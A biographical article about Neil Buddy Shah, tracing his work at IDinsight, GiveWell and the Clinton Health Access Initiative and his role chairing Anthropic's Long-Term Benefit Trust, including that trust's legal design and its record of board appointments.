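# Neil Buddy Shah: from IDinsight and the Clinton Health Access Initiative to Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

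## Training in medicine and economics, and the founding of IDinsight (to 2020)

Neil Buddy Shah is a physician and development economist. He is chief executive of the Clinton Health Access Initiative (CHAI), a global health organization that works in low- and middle-income countries, and he chairs the Long-Term Benefit Trust, the body that elects a majority of the board of the AI company Anthropic. The Skoll Foundation's profile *Neil Buddy Shah* also lists him as vice chair of the Prevail Fund, which runs philanthropic initiatives of a billion dollars or more. Earlier he co-founded IDinsight, a non-profit that tests anti-poverty programmes for the governments and charities that run them. He led it until 2020 and still sits on its board.

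Shah holds a bachelor's degree in economics from Harvard, an MD with special distinction in global health policy from Albert Einstein College of Medicine in New York, and a master's in public administration and international development from Harvard Kennedy School. As an undergraduate, he read the political philosopher John Rawls and came to think that people mostly do not deserve their place in society, since birth and even talent are matters of luck. He went to medical school to help underserved patients, but he told The Chronicle of Philanthropy (*Harvard Pals Unite to Tackle Tough Causes*, 2016) that he grew frustrated with treating one patient at a time while the broader causes remained.

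Early in his career, according to his Ideas for India profile, Shah coordinated randomized trials in health and governance in India with the Jameel Poverty Action Lab (J-PAL), a research centre at MIT, and helped design the World Bank's strategy for evaluating programmes to strengthen local government across India. He also co-wrote a Harvard Business School case study on turning research findings into policy in Kenya.

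### What the trials measured, and why officials often ignored them

J-PAL mainly does impact evaluation, which measures how much a programme changed people's lives compared with what would have happened without it. Evaluators can't observe that alternative outcome, so they have to estimate it. Comparing people before and after the programme isn't enough, because harvests, prices and other programmes also change in the meantime. A randomized controlled trial assigns people or places to the programme by lot. With enough people or places, the groups with and without the programme should be much alike in everything else, so the evaluator can attribute a later difference to the programme.

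One J-PAL trial, run in India from 2004 to 2007 with the charity Seva Mandir, tested ways to get more children vaccinated. Some villages got reliable monthly immunization camps, others got camps plus small awards for families who came, and a control group got neither. The camps alone raised the share of fully immunized children from 6% to 18%, and camps with awards raised it to 39%. The awards also halved the cost per fully immunized child, from $56 to $28, because more children came to each camp. Funders can compare programmes using measures like this of cost-effectiveness, the good a programme does per dollar.

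Two of IDinsight's founders had worked on this trial, probably Shah and Andrew Fraker, the two who came from J-PAL. Shah, Wang and colleagues (2015) wrote in *Evaluations with impact* that they knew of no significant expansion of the programme in the eight years after the study. Seva Mandir itself immunized only 1,324 children in 2014.

They put much of the blame on incentives. Academics need publications, and journals favor novel findings. A charity that runs remedial classes may badly need to know whether to put four, eight or twelve pupils with each assistant, but few academics would spend a year and a half finding out. Evaluations were also slow. In a random sample of 113 impact evaluations, publication came more than four years after the last data collection on average, compared with about one year for evaluations that governments had commissioned. By then the official who asked the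 question may have left. Evaluations were also expensive, with the World Bank's averaging $500,000 each.

Another worry was that a good result in one place would not hold in another. In Kenya, researchers randomly assigned schools to get extra teachers on short contracts, either from the charity World Vision or from the government. Both ran the scheme at the same time and in similar areas. Test scores rose in the World Vision schools but hardly moved in the government ones, so a minister who had read only the World Vision result would have expected too much of the government scheme.

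### The founders and the founding year

Shah, Fraker, Esther Wang and Paul Wang met as students at Harvard Kennedy School. Esther Wang had worked as a management consultant at Bain, and Paul Wang at McKinsey. An email that Shah called "mysterious" invited the group to meet a possible donor in New York. Three of them took the bus from Boston and came away with a promise of $100,000. Ronald Abraham, another Kennedy School graduate, joined shortly after IDinsight launched, and the organization counts him as a fifth co-founder.

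Sources disagree on the year IDinsight was founded. The Chronicle of Philanthropy dates the launch and the grant to 2011. Shah wrote in 2020 that he had co-founded the organization eight years earlier, and Harvard Kennedy School's *Esther Wang* dates her service from 2012. IDinsight probably began with the seed money in 2011, and the founders probably counted their service from 2012, when the work began in earnest. Shah and Wang also won an Echoing Green fellowship for social entrepreneurs that year.

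### Decision-focused evaluation

The founders responded to the complaint with what they called decision-focused evaluation, in which the client's upcoming decision determines the study's question, cost, precision and deadline.

The work starts with the client, such as a health ministry, and a decision it has not yet made. Client and evaluator write out the steps by which the programme should work (nets reach households, people sleep under them, fewer catch malaria) and look for the step they know least about. Then they ask whether a study is worth its cost by comparing what the client would probably achieve by deciding now with what it would achieve with better evidence. If the ministry has already made up its mind, a study has no value by this test. Shah and colleagues exclude evaluations meant to legitimise a settled plan.

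Next the evaluator offers a menu of designs in plain language. Their specimen menu had four entries:

| Design | Time | Cost | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomized trial, long follow-up | 4 years | $1 million | Slow and expensive |
| Randomized trial, short follow-up | 1 year | $300,000 | Needs an early indicator that tracks the final outcome |
| Comparison of changes in places with and without the programme, short follow-up | 1 year | $300,000 | Needs an early indicator and more assumptions |
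| Statistical analysis of past programme data | 3 months | $30,000 | Rests on assumptions about what would have happened anyway |

The client's decision also determines how precise a study must be, since the study need only be large enough to detect an effect that would change the client's mind. A later IDinsight working paper, *Informing specific decisions with data and evidence*, applies the same reasoning to statistics. Researchers conventionally accept a 5% risk of concluding that a programme works when it doesn't. That standard suits sceptical academic readers, but a policymaker may reasonably act on less certainty. For some clients, a statement like "programme A has a 60% chance of being better than programme B" is more useful than a pass-or-fail result.

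Finally, the evaluator runs the study in the place where the client would expand the programme, under much the same conditions. This reduces the Kenyan problem but doesn't remove it. The client then acts on the result and returns with the next question to study.

### Latrine loans in Cambodia

IDinsight's first major project was for iDE, a charity that trains local manufacturers in Cambodia to make and sell latrines. iDE wanted to know what households would pay. In two provinces where it had already been selling, only 3% of the households still without a latrine would pay the market price in cash, compared with about 20% in four northern provinces. According to *Understanding Willingness to Pay for Sanitary Latrines in Rural Cambodia* (Shah, Shirrell and colleagues, 2013), the first findings led to a new question about whether loans would help.

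*Microcredit and willingness to pay for environmental quality* (Ben Yishay, Fraker and colleagues, 2017), which Shah co-authored, describes the trial that followed. IDinsight picked 30 villages in Kampong Thom province and invited 1,383 households without a latrine to a sales meeting. Households in 15 randomly chosen villages could pay with a loan of up to 12 months, while those in the other 15 had to pay in full on delivery.

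The sales staff used a bidding game to find the most that each household would pay. In the cash villages, they started at $75 and lowered the price until the household accepted, then raised it in smaller steps until the household refused. The household then chose a sealed envelope containing a random price between $20 and $50. It bought the latrine at that price if the price was no higher than its bid; otherwise, there was no sale. Households did best to bid the most they were willing to pay, because a higher bid risked committing them to a price above that amount and a lower one risked losing a sale they would have accepted. All households practised with a box of cookies before bidding on the latrine.

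In villages where loans were offered, households were willing to pay $51.80 on average for a latrine, compared with $29.90 in villages where they had to pay cash. At $40, roughly the cost of supplying a latrine, more than 60% would buy with a loan and 25% without one. The study took three and a half months and cost under $60,000. IDinsight estimated that selling as many latrines across rural Cambodia without loans would require $5.7 million in subsidies. By that estimate, the study paid for itself if it made iDE just over one percentage point more likely to expand the loans.

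iDE did decide to expand them, and ran into a shortage of lenders. It wanted to sell at least 36,000 latrines a year on credit, while its microfinance partners could make only 10,000 loans. The Chronicle of Philanthropy reported in *Data at the Speed of Life* (2016) that iDE had raised its latrine budget after the study and had sold more than 210,000 since, though with loans so scarce most of those buyers probably paid cash.

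Researchers who returned a year and a half to two years after the sale found low installation rates in both groups. Many households wanted solid walls and a roof around the latrine, but these cost about $200 and the loans did not cover them. Households whose neighbours had bought latrines were also less likely to install their own. The 2013 report to iDE had raised the possibility of increasing rural latrine coverage from 20% to 60%, assuming that buyers would install their latrines. The quick study answered iDE's question about sales correctly but was much less informative about sanitation, which was the purpose of selling latrines.

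Two studies in Zambia led to national decisions just as quickly. In 2013 health officials asked whether to give a $4 "mama kit" to women who gave birth in a clinic. A three-month randomized trial in two rural districts found that the kits raised clinic births by 47%, at an estimated $3,414 per death averted. IDinsight inferred the deaths averted from earlier research on clinic births rather than counting them. CHAI, which Shah would later run, helped fund the trial, and the government put the kits on its essential medicines list nine months after commissioning it. In 2014 a $150,000 trial helped persuade the malaria control centre to let communities hand out bed nets at places such as schools and churches instead of door to door. IDinsight put the saving at up to $2 million.

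### The objection, and a conversation with GiveWell

Markus Goldstein, a World Bank economist whom Shah and colleagues had interviewed for their 2015 paper, replied to it on the World Bank's blog in February 2016. He did not find the distinction between decision-focused and knowledge-focused studies helpful. He argued that knowledge is portable, and that policymakers rarely copy a programme whole but instead adapt lessons about what worked. He also argued that researchers can deal with slow publication by sharing results early. Short surveys, he added, can miss benefits outside a programme's intended sector, and there are good reasons to wait for later outcomes.

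Shah and colleagues had already conceded much of this. They expected decision-focused studies to add less to global evidence and very little to theory, partly because many would go unpublished, and they wanted academic studies to continue for those purposes. The Cambodian trial was their best counterexample. Ben Yishay and colleagues published it in an academic journal as, to their knowledge, the first randomized trial of how small loans affect willingness to pay for sanitation. Yet they also admitted that their short questionnaire could not show whether the loans worked because households could not otherwise borrow or because they put too little weight on the future. Goldstein feared losing that kind of knowledge, and the installation figures support him on the value of waiting. His point about early sharing does not apply when no academic wants to study an official's question.

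The two kinds of study can also follow one another, as in a plan that Shah discussed with Elie Hassenfeld, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell. GiveWell wanted to help create charities around programmes with promising evidence, and asked how to pilot and test one. GiveWell's notes, *A conversation with Neil Buddy Shah on March 30, 2014*, set out three steps. The first is to find a partner that already works in the region and could eventually run the programme at scale, which for GiveWell meant being able to use about $2 million to $5 million a year. Few groups other than governments could do that, so several small charities might have to share the pilot under a central manager. The second step is to adapt the programme to local conditions while keeping the features that matter. The third is to evaluate it on the few outcomes that would affect the decision to expand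 it.

They discussed four candidates. Shah preferred places IDinsight knew, which counted in favour of immunization incentives in India (the programme from the J-PAL trial) and against eyeglasses for schoolchildren in China. IDinsight was short of staff, so fieldwork could not begin before mid-to-late summer 2014, though planning could start sooner.

Shah explained what determines the cost of a study but did not give a figure. Surveying costs more when villages are far apart and less when the partner keeps good records. Measuring whether people sleep under a bed net is cheaper than measuring malaria, which is rarer and takes longer to observe. Smaller effects also cost more to detect, because halving the effect a study must detect generally quadruples the number of people it needs. In the paper of the following year, he and his colleagues put the cost of decision-focused studies at $10,000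 to $500,000.

### Growth and the handover to Ruth Levine

By mid-2016 IDinsight had about 70 staff, around 40 projects under way and offices in San Francisco, New Delhi, Nairobi and Lusaka. The Gates Foundation had given it nearly $1.5 million the year before to test the programmes of three agricultural grantees. Donors paid for most of the evaluations, although IDinsight's model was built on clients' demand, and it wanted more clients to pay for their own.

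IDinsight also took on work beyond single studies. From 2013 it kept full-time staff inside the electricity company of the Indian state of Bihar, which was collecting 48 cents of every dollar it billed. IDinsight later helped India's national government build a public data platform. In his farewell letter, *Transitioning from my role as IDinsight's CEO*, Shah listed measuring the preferences of people affected by aid programmes among IDinsight's contributions. For GiveWell, IDinsight surveyed people in Ghana and Kenya on how they weigh saving lives against raising incomes.

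In April 2020 IDinsight (2020) named Ruth Levine its next chief executive, with her transition to begin on 15 April. Levine, a development economist, had directed the global development programme at the Hewlett Foundation, which commissioned the 2015 paper. Shah left that summer to become managing director of GiveWell. Levine (2020) wrote in *Dear Development Community* that IDinsight had grown from 5 people to 150.

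Katie Laidlaw chaired the board at the time of the handover. Shah later took over from her and was chair until 12 March 2026, when Abraham succeeded him, as IDinsight (2026) announced. Shah remains a board member. Several online biographies from before the change list him as chair, including the Milken Institute's *Buddy Shah* and CHAI's *Dr. Neil Buddy Shah*.

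## GiveWell and the Clinton Health Access Initiative, 2020 to 2026

GiveWell researches where donations will do the most good and makes grants with donors' money. Former hedge fund analysts founded it in 2007, and one of them, Elie Hassenfeld, is its chief executive. According to GiveWell's *Metrics Report 2025*, about 95% of the money it raised that year came from donors who did not restrict it to a particular charity.

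Shah became GiveWell's managing director in July 2020. At IDinsight he had mostly asked whether a programme worked, while GiveWell asked whether it was the best use of a donor's money. He found that the answers to these two questions differed more than he had expected. In a December 2023 talk with Hassenfeld (transcribed in GiveWell 2023), he gave the example of bed nets, a proven way to prevent malaria, in Guinea and Chad. Both countries have a great deal of malaria, but GiveWell had estimated that a dollar spent on nets did eight times as much good in Guinea as in Chad, because the countries differed in death rates, how many people already had nets and the cost of delivery.

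### How GiveWell ranks programmes

GiveWell compares programmes with giving poor people cash without conditions, using the charity GiveDirectly as its benchmark. In 2022 and 2023 GiveWell generally funded a programme only if it expected each dollar to do at least ten times as much good as a dollar given in cash.

One grant from Shah's time at CHAI illustrates the calculation. In 2023 CHAI proposed giving oral rehydration solution and zinc, a cheap treatment for diarrhoea, to every household with a child under five in the Nigerian state of Bauchi. GiveWell's *Clinton Health Access Initiative — Oral Rehydration Solution and Zinc Distribution* put the cost at $2.74 per child for 1.5 million children, or about $4.1 million in total. GiveWell guessed that the share of children treated when they had diarrhoea would rise from 46% to 63%. Among untreated children, about 1.3% would die of diarrhoea-related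 causes within a year, and treatment would cut that risk by 60%. Multiplying these figures gives about 2,000 deaths averted, at a cost of roughly $2,100 each.

To compare this with cash, GiveWell has to decide how much preventing a death is worth relative to raising incomes. It assigned 113 units of value to each death averted and about 0.0034 units to each dollar of cash transfers. On those weights, the programme does 16 times as much good as cash. GiveWell raised the estimate to 17 times after adding savings on medical care and benefits later in life, and allowing for the chance that the government would have paid anyway.

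The weight of 113 is a moral judgement, and the result depends heavily on it. Across GiveWell's range of 50 to 200, the estimate runs from 7 times cash, which is below the bar, to 30 times. IDinsight had surveyed people in Ghana and Kenya about this same trade-off.

GiveWell's method is close to that of effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find the most effective ways to help others. Its followers also work on animal welfare and on preventing global catastrophes, including ones that AI might cause, but Shah worked mainly on global health in these years. He spoke at EA Global, the movement's conference, in San Francisco in 2018. According to a reader's comment under GiveWell's *Introducing our new Managing Director*, he said that effective altruists should stay rigorous, consider riskier programmes and give some weight to the moral preferences of the people they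 help.

### The plan for $1 billion a year

Hassenfeld hired Shah onto GiveWell's staff to help set strategy and to lead its dealings with the wider development world, which it had not made a priority before. Shah was to meet the heads of aid institutions, write articles, speak at conferences and look for grants that GiveWell could fund jointly with others. He would also lead the grantmaking for the opportunities he found.

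In November 2021 GiveWell announced that it aimed to find and fund about $1 billion of highly cost-effective programmes a year by 2025. It also said it would hold back about $110 million of that year's money, a fifth of what it expected to raise, because it hoped to find much better uses within a few years. That money came from Open Philanthropy, GiveWell's largest donor, which had committed $300 million for the year. Stephanie Stojanovic, GiveWell's director of development, told Devex that the alternatives to holding it back were to fund programmes below a cost-effectiveness bar GiveWell had already lowered or to give the money to GiveDirectly.

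GiveDirectly's managing director, Joe Huston, objected in Devex's *GiveWell's move to delay $110M reopens debate on giving now vs. later* that GiveWell was "thinking too small" and ignoring the perspectives of people living in poverty. In *Don't wait*, GiveDirectly pointed out that the pandemic had just pushed 150 million people into extreme poverty, and said it had not expected to receive the money. A year later GiveWell had less to spend than it had planned, so it probably put the reserve to good use. That doesn't settle the complaint about whose preferences should count, which is close to one of Shah's arguments from 2018.

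In December 2022, GiveWell added a note to *We aim to cost-effectively direct around $1 billion annually by 2025* (2021) withdrawing the forecast, partly because Open Philanthropy had cut its planned 2022 contribution from $500 million to $350 million. GiveWell directed $397 million in 2024 and missed the target with $427 million in its 2025 reporting year, which ended in January 2026.

GiveWell now expects to pass $1 billion in 2026, according to its *Help Us Respond to Enormous Global Needs*. That is a year late and more than four years after Shah left. Much of the increase comes from Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which raised its 2026 allocation from $175 million to $1 billion and called the increase a "one-off surge". GiveWell still expects to keep growing, with at least $2.5 billion in new malaria funding from 2027 through 2032.

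Shah said that one of GiveWell's biggest constraints was finding cost-effective, evidence-backed organizations that could absorb $50 million or more a year (Cheney, 2022, *Neil Buddy Shah, managing director at GiveWell, joins CHAI as CEO*). Spending $1 billion would take 20 such organizations. When he advised GiveWell in 2014, it was looking for partners that could use $2 million to $5 million. Even in the 2025 reporting year, only one of GiveWell's four top charities, the Against Malaria Foundation, received more than $50 million, though the four had received a total of $302 million the year before.

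CHAI spends about $200 million a year and has working relationships with health ministries in dozens of countries. If more of its programmes could meet GiveWell's standard, donors would have somewhere to put large sums. Shah told Cheney that he saw a chance to combine CHAI's reach with new money from philanthropists who were looking for ways to save lives cheaply.

### How CHAI works

Bill Clinton co-founded CHAI in 2002, at the height of the AIDS epidemic. New drugs had made HIV a condition people could live with, but they cost about $10,000 per patient per year, and most of the people dying of AIDS lived in countries that could not afford them.

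CHAI's response is known as market shaping. As Shah described it, CHAI first brings together large buyers, such as the governments of South Africa and India, donor countries and the Global Fund, which finances the fight against AIDS, tuberculosis and malaria. The buyers promise to purchase a certain volume, and in return manufacturers lower the price to near the cost of producing one more dose. CHAI also helps design licences that protect the patent holder's profits in rich countries.

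A 2017 agreement on TLD, a daily pill that combines three HIV drugs, involved many parties. ViiV Healthcare, which developed one of the drugs, licensed it to the generic manufacturers Mylan and Aurobindo. The Gates Foundation acted as guarantor and CHAI brokered the deal, according to Pharmaceutical Technology. Clayden reported for HIV i-Base that South Africa, Kenya and several aid agencies also took part. The price was about $75 per person per year, compared with about $85 for an older and less effective combination. In August 2023 the Global Fund (2023) announced a price below $45. About 19 million people in poorer countries were taking TLD by then, and production on that scale had lowered costs. Shah was running CHAI in 2023, but the Global Fund made that year's agreement, and most of CHAI's contribution came before he took over.

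CHAI also helps governments get cheap drugs to patients. It works in a country only at the invitation of the head of state or health minister. Its staff in the capital advise on buying medicines, organising supply chains, and training and paying health workers, and other staff help districts carry out the plans. CHAI generally does not employ nurses or give injections itself.

This makes relationships with officials important. CHAI cultivates civil servants who stay in their jobs when governments change, and tries to act quickly when a sympathetic minister takes office. After Muhammad Ali Pate became Nigeria's health minister in 2023, he told Shah that he had five years to make large changes, including reducing maternal and newborn deaths. Shah flew to Abuja the following week.

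### Appointment and the work with GiveWell

CHAI's board announced Shah's appointment as chief executive on 14 April 2022, and he took over on 14 June. Joy Phumaphi and Ann Veneman had run CHAI as interim co-chief executives since Iain Barton stepped down in July 2021. Board chairman Alan Schwartz praised Shah's experience as a founder, chief executive and funder. CHAI (2022) also called him a leader in the effective altruism movement and said he would link traditional aid donors with newer philanthropists. Clinton said the appointment made him feel as hopeful as he had at CHAI's founding, according to The Independent's *Clinton Health Access Initiative names Shah as new CEO* (2022). In GiveWell's *Neil Buddy Shah has been appointed CEO*, Hassenfeld called the news "bittersweet" and expected Shah to push CHAI towards the programmes that improve health most per dollar.

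In August 2022 GiveWell recommended a three-year grant of $10.4 million, funded by Open Philanthropy, for some of that work. The grant was to set up an "incubator" inside CHAI, because GiveWell often found promising programmes that no organization was ready to run. The incubator would collect ideas from CHAI's country offices and published research, estimate their cost-effectiveness using GiveWell's method, check the estimates with local staff and test the best ideas on a small scale. GiveWell could then fund the successful ones separately.

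In *Clinton Health Access Initiative* (2022), GiveWell disclosed that Shah was its former managing director and that it had consulted him about the grant. GiveWell considered his appointment a strong signal that CHAI wanted to do more cost-effective work. Its doubts included the lack of a long working relationship and the possibility that CHAI's country teams would have other priorities.

GiveWell gave the incubator a 50% chance of finding, by 2025, programmes that could use $30 million a year for five years and be 12 times as cost-effective as cash transfers. By October 2024 the incubator had led to $23 million in grants, for the Bauchi programme and for preventive tuberculosis treatment in two Indian states. It had also started three pilots or field checks and reviewed about 20 other ideas. GiveWell still expected it to meet its goals. The target was for how much money programmes could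 use, so the grants made by then don't show whether the incubator was on track to meet it.

Bauchi is the best test so far. GiveWell funded a randomized trial along with the distribution. Some areas would get the treatment first and others later, and outside evaluators would compare how many children with diarrhoea in each group received it. Delays in listing households and buying supplies held up the campaign by about eight months, and extensions raised the total budget from $6.6 million to $8.07 million. In March 2026, GiveWell (2026) called the first results promising and said it was considering funding the programme on a large scale. But the trial measures use of the treatment and is too small to detect a change in deaths, so the estimate of 2,000 lives saved will still rest partly on earlier, non-randomized studies.

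In October 2024 GiveWell made a second grant, aimed at the rest of CHAI, of $5.1 million over three years. Most of it was for a team that would estimate the cost-effectiveness of programmes across the organization and advise its leaders on which to pursue, where to run them and how to improve them. According to GiveWell's *Clinton Health Access Initiative (CHAI) — Program Performance Management Grant (October 2024)*, CHAI spends $200 million a year and influences about $400 million of spending once partners' money is included. GiveWell guessed that the team could make a tenth of that $400 million 20% more cost-effective. This would make the grant 16 times as cost-effective as cash transfers, even with a 20% chance of failure.

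Two years into Shah's tenure, GiveWell assumed that CHAI's average programme was only three times as cost-effective as cash transfers, and so believed that most of CHAI's work fell well short of GiveWell's own cost-effectiveness bar. It also worried that the effort would fade if Shah or other committed leaders left. GiveWell admitted that it would probably never know whether the grant had succeeded, because nobody had measured the cost-effectiveness of CHAI's whole portfolio beforehand.

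### After the US aid cuts

In early 2025 the US government froze aid payments, ordered projects to stop and cancelled many of them. GiveWell responded with 25 grants totalling $53 million over its reporting year, for purposes including medical supplies, direct support for programmes and advice to governments. In April it gave CHAI $4.66 million for "technical support units", and it gave the health organization PATH $1.5 million for the same kind of work. These two grants were probably part of the response, with CHAI's staff helping health ministries decide what to protect as money ran short.

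That September CHAI announced the best-known price agreement of Shah's tenure, for lenacapavir, a Gilead Sciences injection that protects against HIV for six months. The branded version costs around $28,000 a year, according to Radar Africa's *Landmark deal slashes lenacapavir price to $40 for 120 countries*. Under the agreement, the Indian company Dr. Reddy's will sell a generic version for $40 a year in 120 low- and middle-income countries from 2027, once regulators approve it. That is about the price of a year of daily HIV-prevention pills. People starting the injections also need a short course of tablets, which will cost at most $17.

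CHAI (2025) credits several other organisations. CHAI brokered the agreement in partnership with Unitaid, a global health agency that backed the deal, and Wits RHI, a South African research institute. Gilead had licensed six generic manufacturers the year before, and the Gates Foundation reached a separate agreement with one of them, Hetero. The Global Fund and PEPFAR, the US government's HIV programme, had pledged to buy lenacapavir for up to two million people before the generics arrive.

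Shah called the agreement a new model for bringing medicines to poor countries, which have often waited a decade or more for them. The generic version should arrive just under two years after rich countries approved the original. But Gilead's licences leave out some countries that need the drug, and the number of infections prevented will depend on how many people receive it through government and donor funding.

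### Cost-effectiveness and what governments want

In their 2023 talk, Hassenfeld asked Shah why CHAI did anything other than run the most cost-effective programmes. Shah replied that, in practice, CHAI has to support the priorities of the governments that invite it. Ministers often want specialist hospitals, or programmes for diabetes and heart disease. These save far fewer lives per dollar in countries where many children still die of malaria and diarrhoea, and tend to serve older and better-off people. Shah thought such requests partly reflected the influence of powerful groups, but he also thought it reasonable for a country to want its own specialists. He was reluctant to call government demand a constraint, because CHAI's effectiveness comes from working with governments.

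At CHAI, Shah also had to take donors' preferences into account. He described one donor who wanted to improve children's health in a particular region with a particular kind of technology. In such cases, he would usually find a CHAI project that fitted, then try to interest the donor in others that could do more good. He said GiveWell had the luxury of refusing such requests.

Shah also raised a more fundamental objection, that ranking programmes by cost-effectiveness can mean treating today's prices and budgets as fixed. When HIV treatment cost $10,000 per patient, some economists considered it a poor use of aid. They did not fully allow for how far prices could fall, or foresee that PEPFAR would bring billions of dollars in new money that did not come at the expense of other health programmes. A funder who had followed the early estimates might have refused to pay for the work that brought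 the price down.

Shah accepted the point but said that calling a project transformational was "a very easy out to basically do whatever you want". He proposed writing down every assumption that would have to hold for the project to succeed, estimating how likely each one was, and funding the project if it still looked like a good bet. Where possible, the funder should then test it. He gave the example of New Incentives, a charity that pays small sums to parents in Nigeria who have their children vaccinated. GiveWell backed it before anyone knew whether it would be cost-effective, and it later became one of GiveWell's top charities.

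This works better for a new programme than for a change to a whole health system, where the benefits may take decades and nobody can say with much confidence what would have happened otherwise. CHAI had tried several times to build national systems for tracking disease outbreaks, and some of them failed. Even when the software worked, ministries with many other priorities found it hard to act on the data. Shah still wanted to make some investments of this kind and encouraged GiveWell to take more risks. HIV treatment shows that such investments can do enormous good, but it is one success picked out in hindsight, and any estimate of their value should also count the failed tracking systems.

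### The Prevail Fund and other boards

Shah is still CHAI's chief executive, according to its staff page and an October 2026 mention in Fortune. He is also vice chair and a founding board member of the Prevail Fund, according to the Skoll Foundation. The fund's chair is Andrew Youn, who co-founded One Acre Fund, a charity for small farmers. Prevail's main project is to raise and spend $1 billion over 13 years on teaching at least 27.5 million children in 11 countries to read and do arithmetic, according to the grants database Granted AI.

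The billion dollars is a goal, and the fund is still small. Tax filings compiled in Grantable's *Prevail Fund* show assets of $13.2 million and grants of $1.58 million for 2024. Shah has held positions at both the fund and CHAI, which received $100,000 from the fund for work on clean cooling.

Shah's Clinton Health Access Initiative (CHAI) page lists him on the boards of Educate Girls, Giving Green, IDinsight and Harvard Law School's Institute to End Mass Incarceration. It still lists him as IDinsight's chair, which is out of date, so other entries may be too. Shah previously held a seat for private foundations on the Global Fund's board, including when CHAI appointed him.

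## Joining Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, 2023 to 2025

In September 2023, fifteen months after taking over CHAI, Shah became chair of the Long-Term Benefit Trust at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude AI models. Anthropic's seven co-founders had left OpenAI and started the company in 2021. They thought AI could soon become immensely powerful and that laws and social norms did not yet constrain the companies developing it. They also thought good safety research required building the most advanced models, which is expensive. Anthropic therefore needed investors, but the founders wanted someone other than investors to have a say in who ran the company.

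### Why a public benefit corporation added a trust

In an ordinary American company, stockholders elect the directors, can remove them, and are the only people who can sue them for neglecting their duties. Companies also often pay directors in stock. Directors therefore have strong reasons to put stockholders' financial interests first.

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must also weigh a public purpose and the interests of the people the company affects. Its stated purpose is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity. This legal form makes it harder for stockholders to sue the board for putting safety ahead of profit, but it gives the public no obvious way to sue if the board puts profit first. Brian Israel, Anthropic's general counsel, told Time in May 2024 that the form gives the board "a flexibility,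 not a mandate".

Anthropic said in its 2023 announcement that it wanted more than this because the general public, unlike customers and suppliers, can't bargain with a company over side effects such as pollution. It expected AI's side effects to be unusually large, ranging from economic disruption to threats to humanity. As an example of the conflict this could cause, Israel said that launching a model early gives a company more time with the best model on the market, while testing it for longer makes safety researchers more confident in it, so directors who answer only to stockholders have a reason to launch early.

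### The 2023 design

The idea for the trust dates from 2021, when Anthropic wrote a "Long-Term Benefit Committee" into the documents for its first major funding round. The committee was not due to elect a director until 2023, so Anthropic had lawyers look for weaknesses and improve the legal structure in the meantime. Three of those lawyers, John Morley, David Berger and Amy Simmerman, described the result in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023).

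Anthropic created a special class of shares, Class T stock, and issued it to the trust. The stock originally carried a very small financial claim, but Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes it as having no economic rights. The stock matters because its holder can elect and remove certain directors. The trust would start with one of five board seats, then get a second, and finally a third, giving it a majority.

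The last step, which entitled the trust to its third seat, was due by 24 May 2027 or eight months after the board determined that Anthropic had raised $6 billion, whichever came first. Large investments by Amazon and Google brought it forward by two and a half years, to November 2024.

The Long-Term Benefit Trust is a "purpose trust", which Delaware law allows to serve a goal rather than particular people, and its goal matches Anthropic's own public purpose. The trustees must use their powers to make Anthropic balance its stockholders' returns against that purpose and the interests of the people the company affects. Anthropic expected them to leave ordinary business alone and concentrate on rare, high-stakes questions, such as whether its leaders had good incentives to check new models for catastrophic risks.

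Besides electing directors, the trustees have rights to information. Anthropic must give them advance notice of certain major actions, including at least five days' notice of a sale or transfer of shares carrying half or more of the votes. They can request any information reasonably suited to the trust's purpose, although Anthropic can refuse in some cases, such as to protect customers' confidential data. The safety policy Anthropic published that month also required the board to consult the trust before changing the policy.

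Trustees serve one-year terms, which Morley and colleagues said would make their peers re-evaluate them often. The terms are renewable in practice, since three of the first trustees stayed for more than two years. Anthropic chose the first group, and the trustees choose new members after consulting the directors and chief executive. Trustees cannot have a financial stake in the company. The 2023 announcement did not mention any pay for them.

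A large enough supermajority of stockholders can change the trust or its powers without the trustees' consent. Anthropic called this a "failsafe" and said the required supermajority would grow as the trust gained seats.

### The first trustees, and Shah as chair

Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees after a year of searching and interviewing. According to Time, the company's executives wanted expertise in AI safety, national security and social enterprise.

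Shah fit the third, as did Kanika Bahl, chief executive of Evidence Action, a charity that works on health in poor countries. Jason Matheny ran the RAND Corporation, a research organization known for its national security work. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, had founded the Alignment Research Center. Zach Robinson was interim chief executive of Effective Ventures US, an effective altruism organization, and later ran the Centre for Effective Altruism.

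Three of the five trustees came from global health or effective altruism, and Shah had ties to both. Christiano's field, AI safety, is also one of effective altruism's causes.

The September 2023 announcement lists Shah as chair, so he has held the post from the start. Neither that announcement nor Morley and colleagues' account describes the chair's duties or mentions any extra powers. As chair, Shah has mostly commented publicly on the trust's appointments.

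### Departures, elections and empty seats

The trust soon lost its specialists in national security and AI safety. Matheny stepped down in December 2023 to avoid conflicts of interest with RAND's policy work. Christiano left in April 2024 to take a job at the US government's AI Safety Institute. The trustees did not add anyone until June 2025, so for about fourteen months the trust consisted of Shah, Bahl and Robinson, who all came from global health or effective altruism.

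During that period the trustees elected two directors. The first was Jay Kreps, co-founder and chief executive of the data company Confluent, whose appointment Anthropic announced in May 2024. The trust had been due to elect someone in autumn 2023, and Anthropic did not explain the delay. Luke Muehlhauser left the board at the same time as Kreps joined, to focus on his work at Open Philanthropy, so the board still had only four members.

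The second was Reed Hastings, co-founder of Netflix, in 2025. Shah cited Hastings's leadership experience, philanthropy and commitment to dealing with AI's effects on society. Anthropic noted that Hastings had just given Bowdoin College $50 million for research on AI and humanity. Hastings also supports One Acre Fund, a charity co-founded by Andrew Youn, Shah's colleague at the Prevail Fund.

Both men were known mainly for building large technology companies. That experience was useful to a fast-growing company like Anthropic, but neither man specialized in the catastrophic risks that Anthropic had given as a reason for creating the trust.

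In June 2025 the trustees chose Richard Fontaine, chief executive of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank. Anthropic said he brought experience from the State Department and the National Security Council. He restored the national security expertise that the trust had lost when Matheny left, but nobody replaced Christiano. The trust ended 2025 with four members, one fewer than it started with. Bahl and Robinson finished their terms in January 2026, according to Anthropic (2026).

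The trust was also slow to fill the board seats it was entitled to:

| Date | Seats the trust could fill | Directors it had elected |
|---|---|---|
| Autumn 2023 | 1 of 5 | None |
| May 2024 | 1 of 5 | 1 (Kreps) |
| July 2024 | 2 of 5 | 1 |
| November 2024 | 3 of 5 | 1 |
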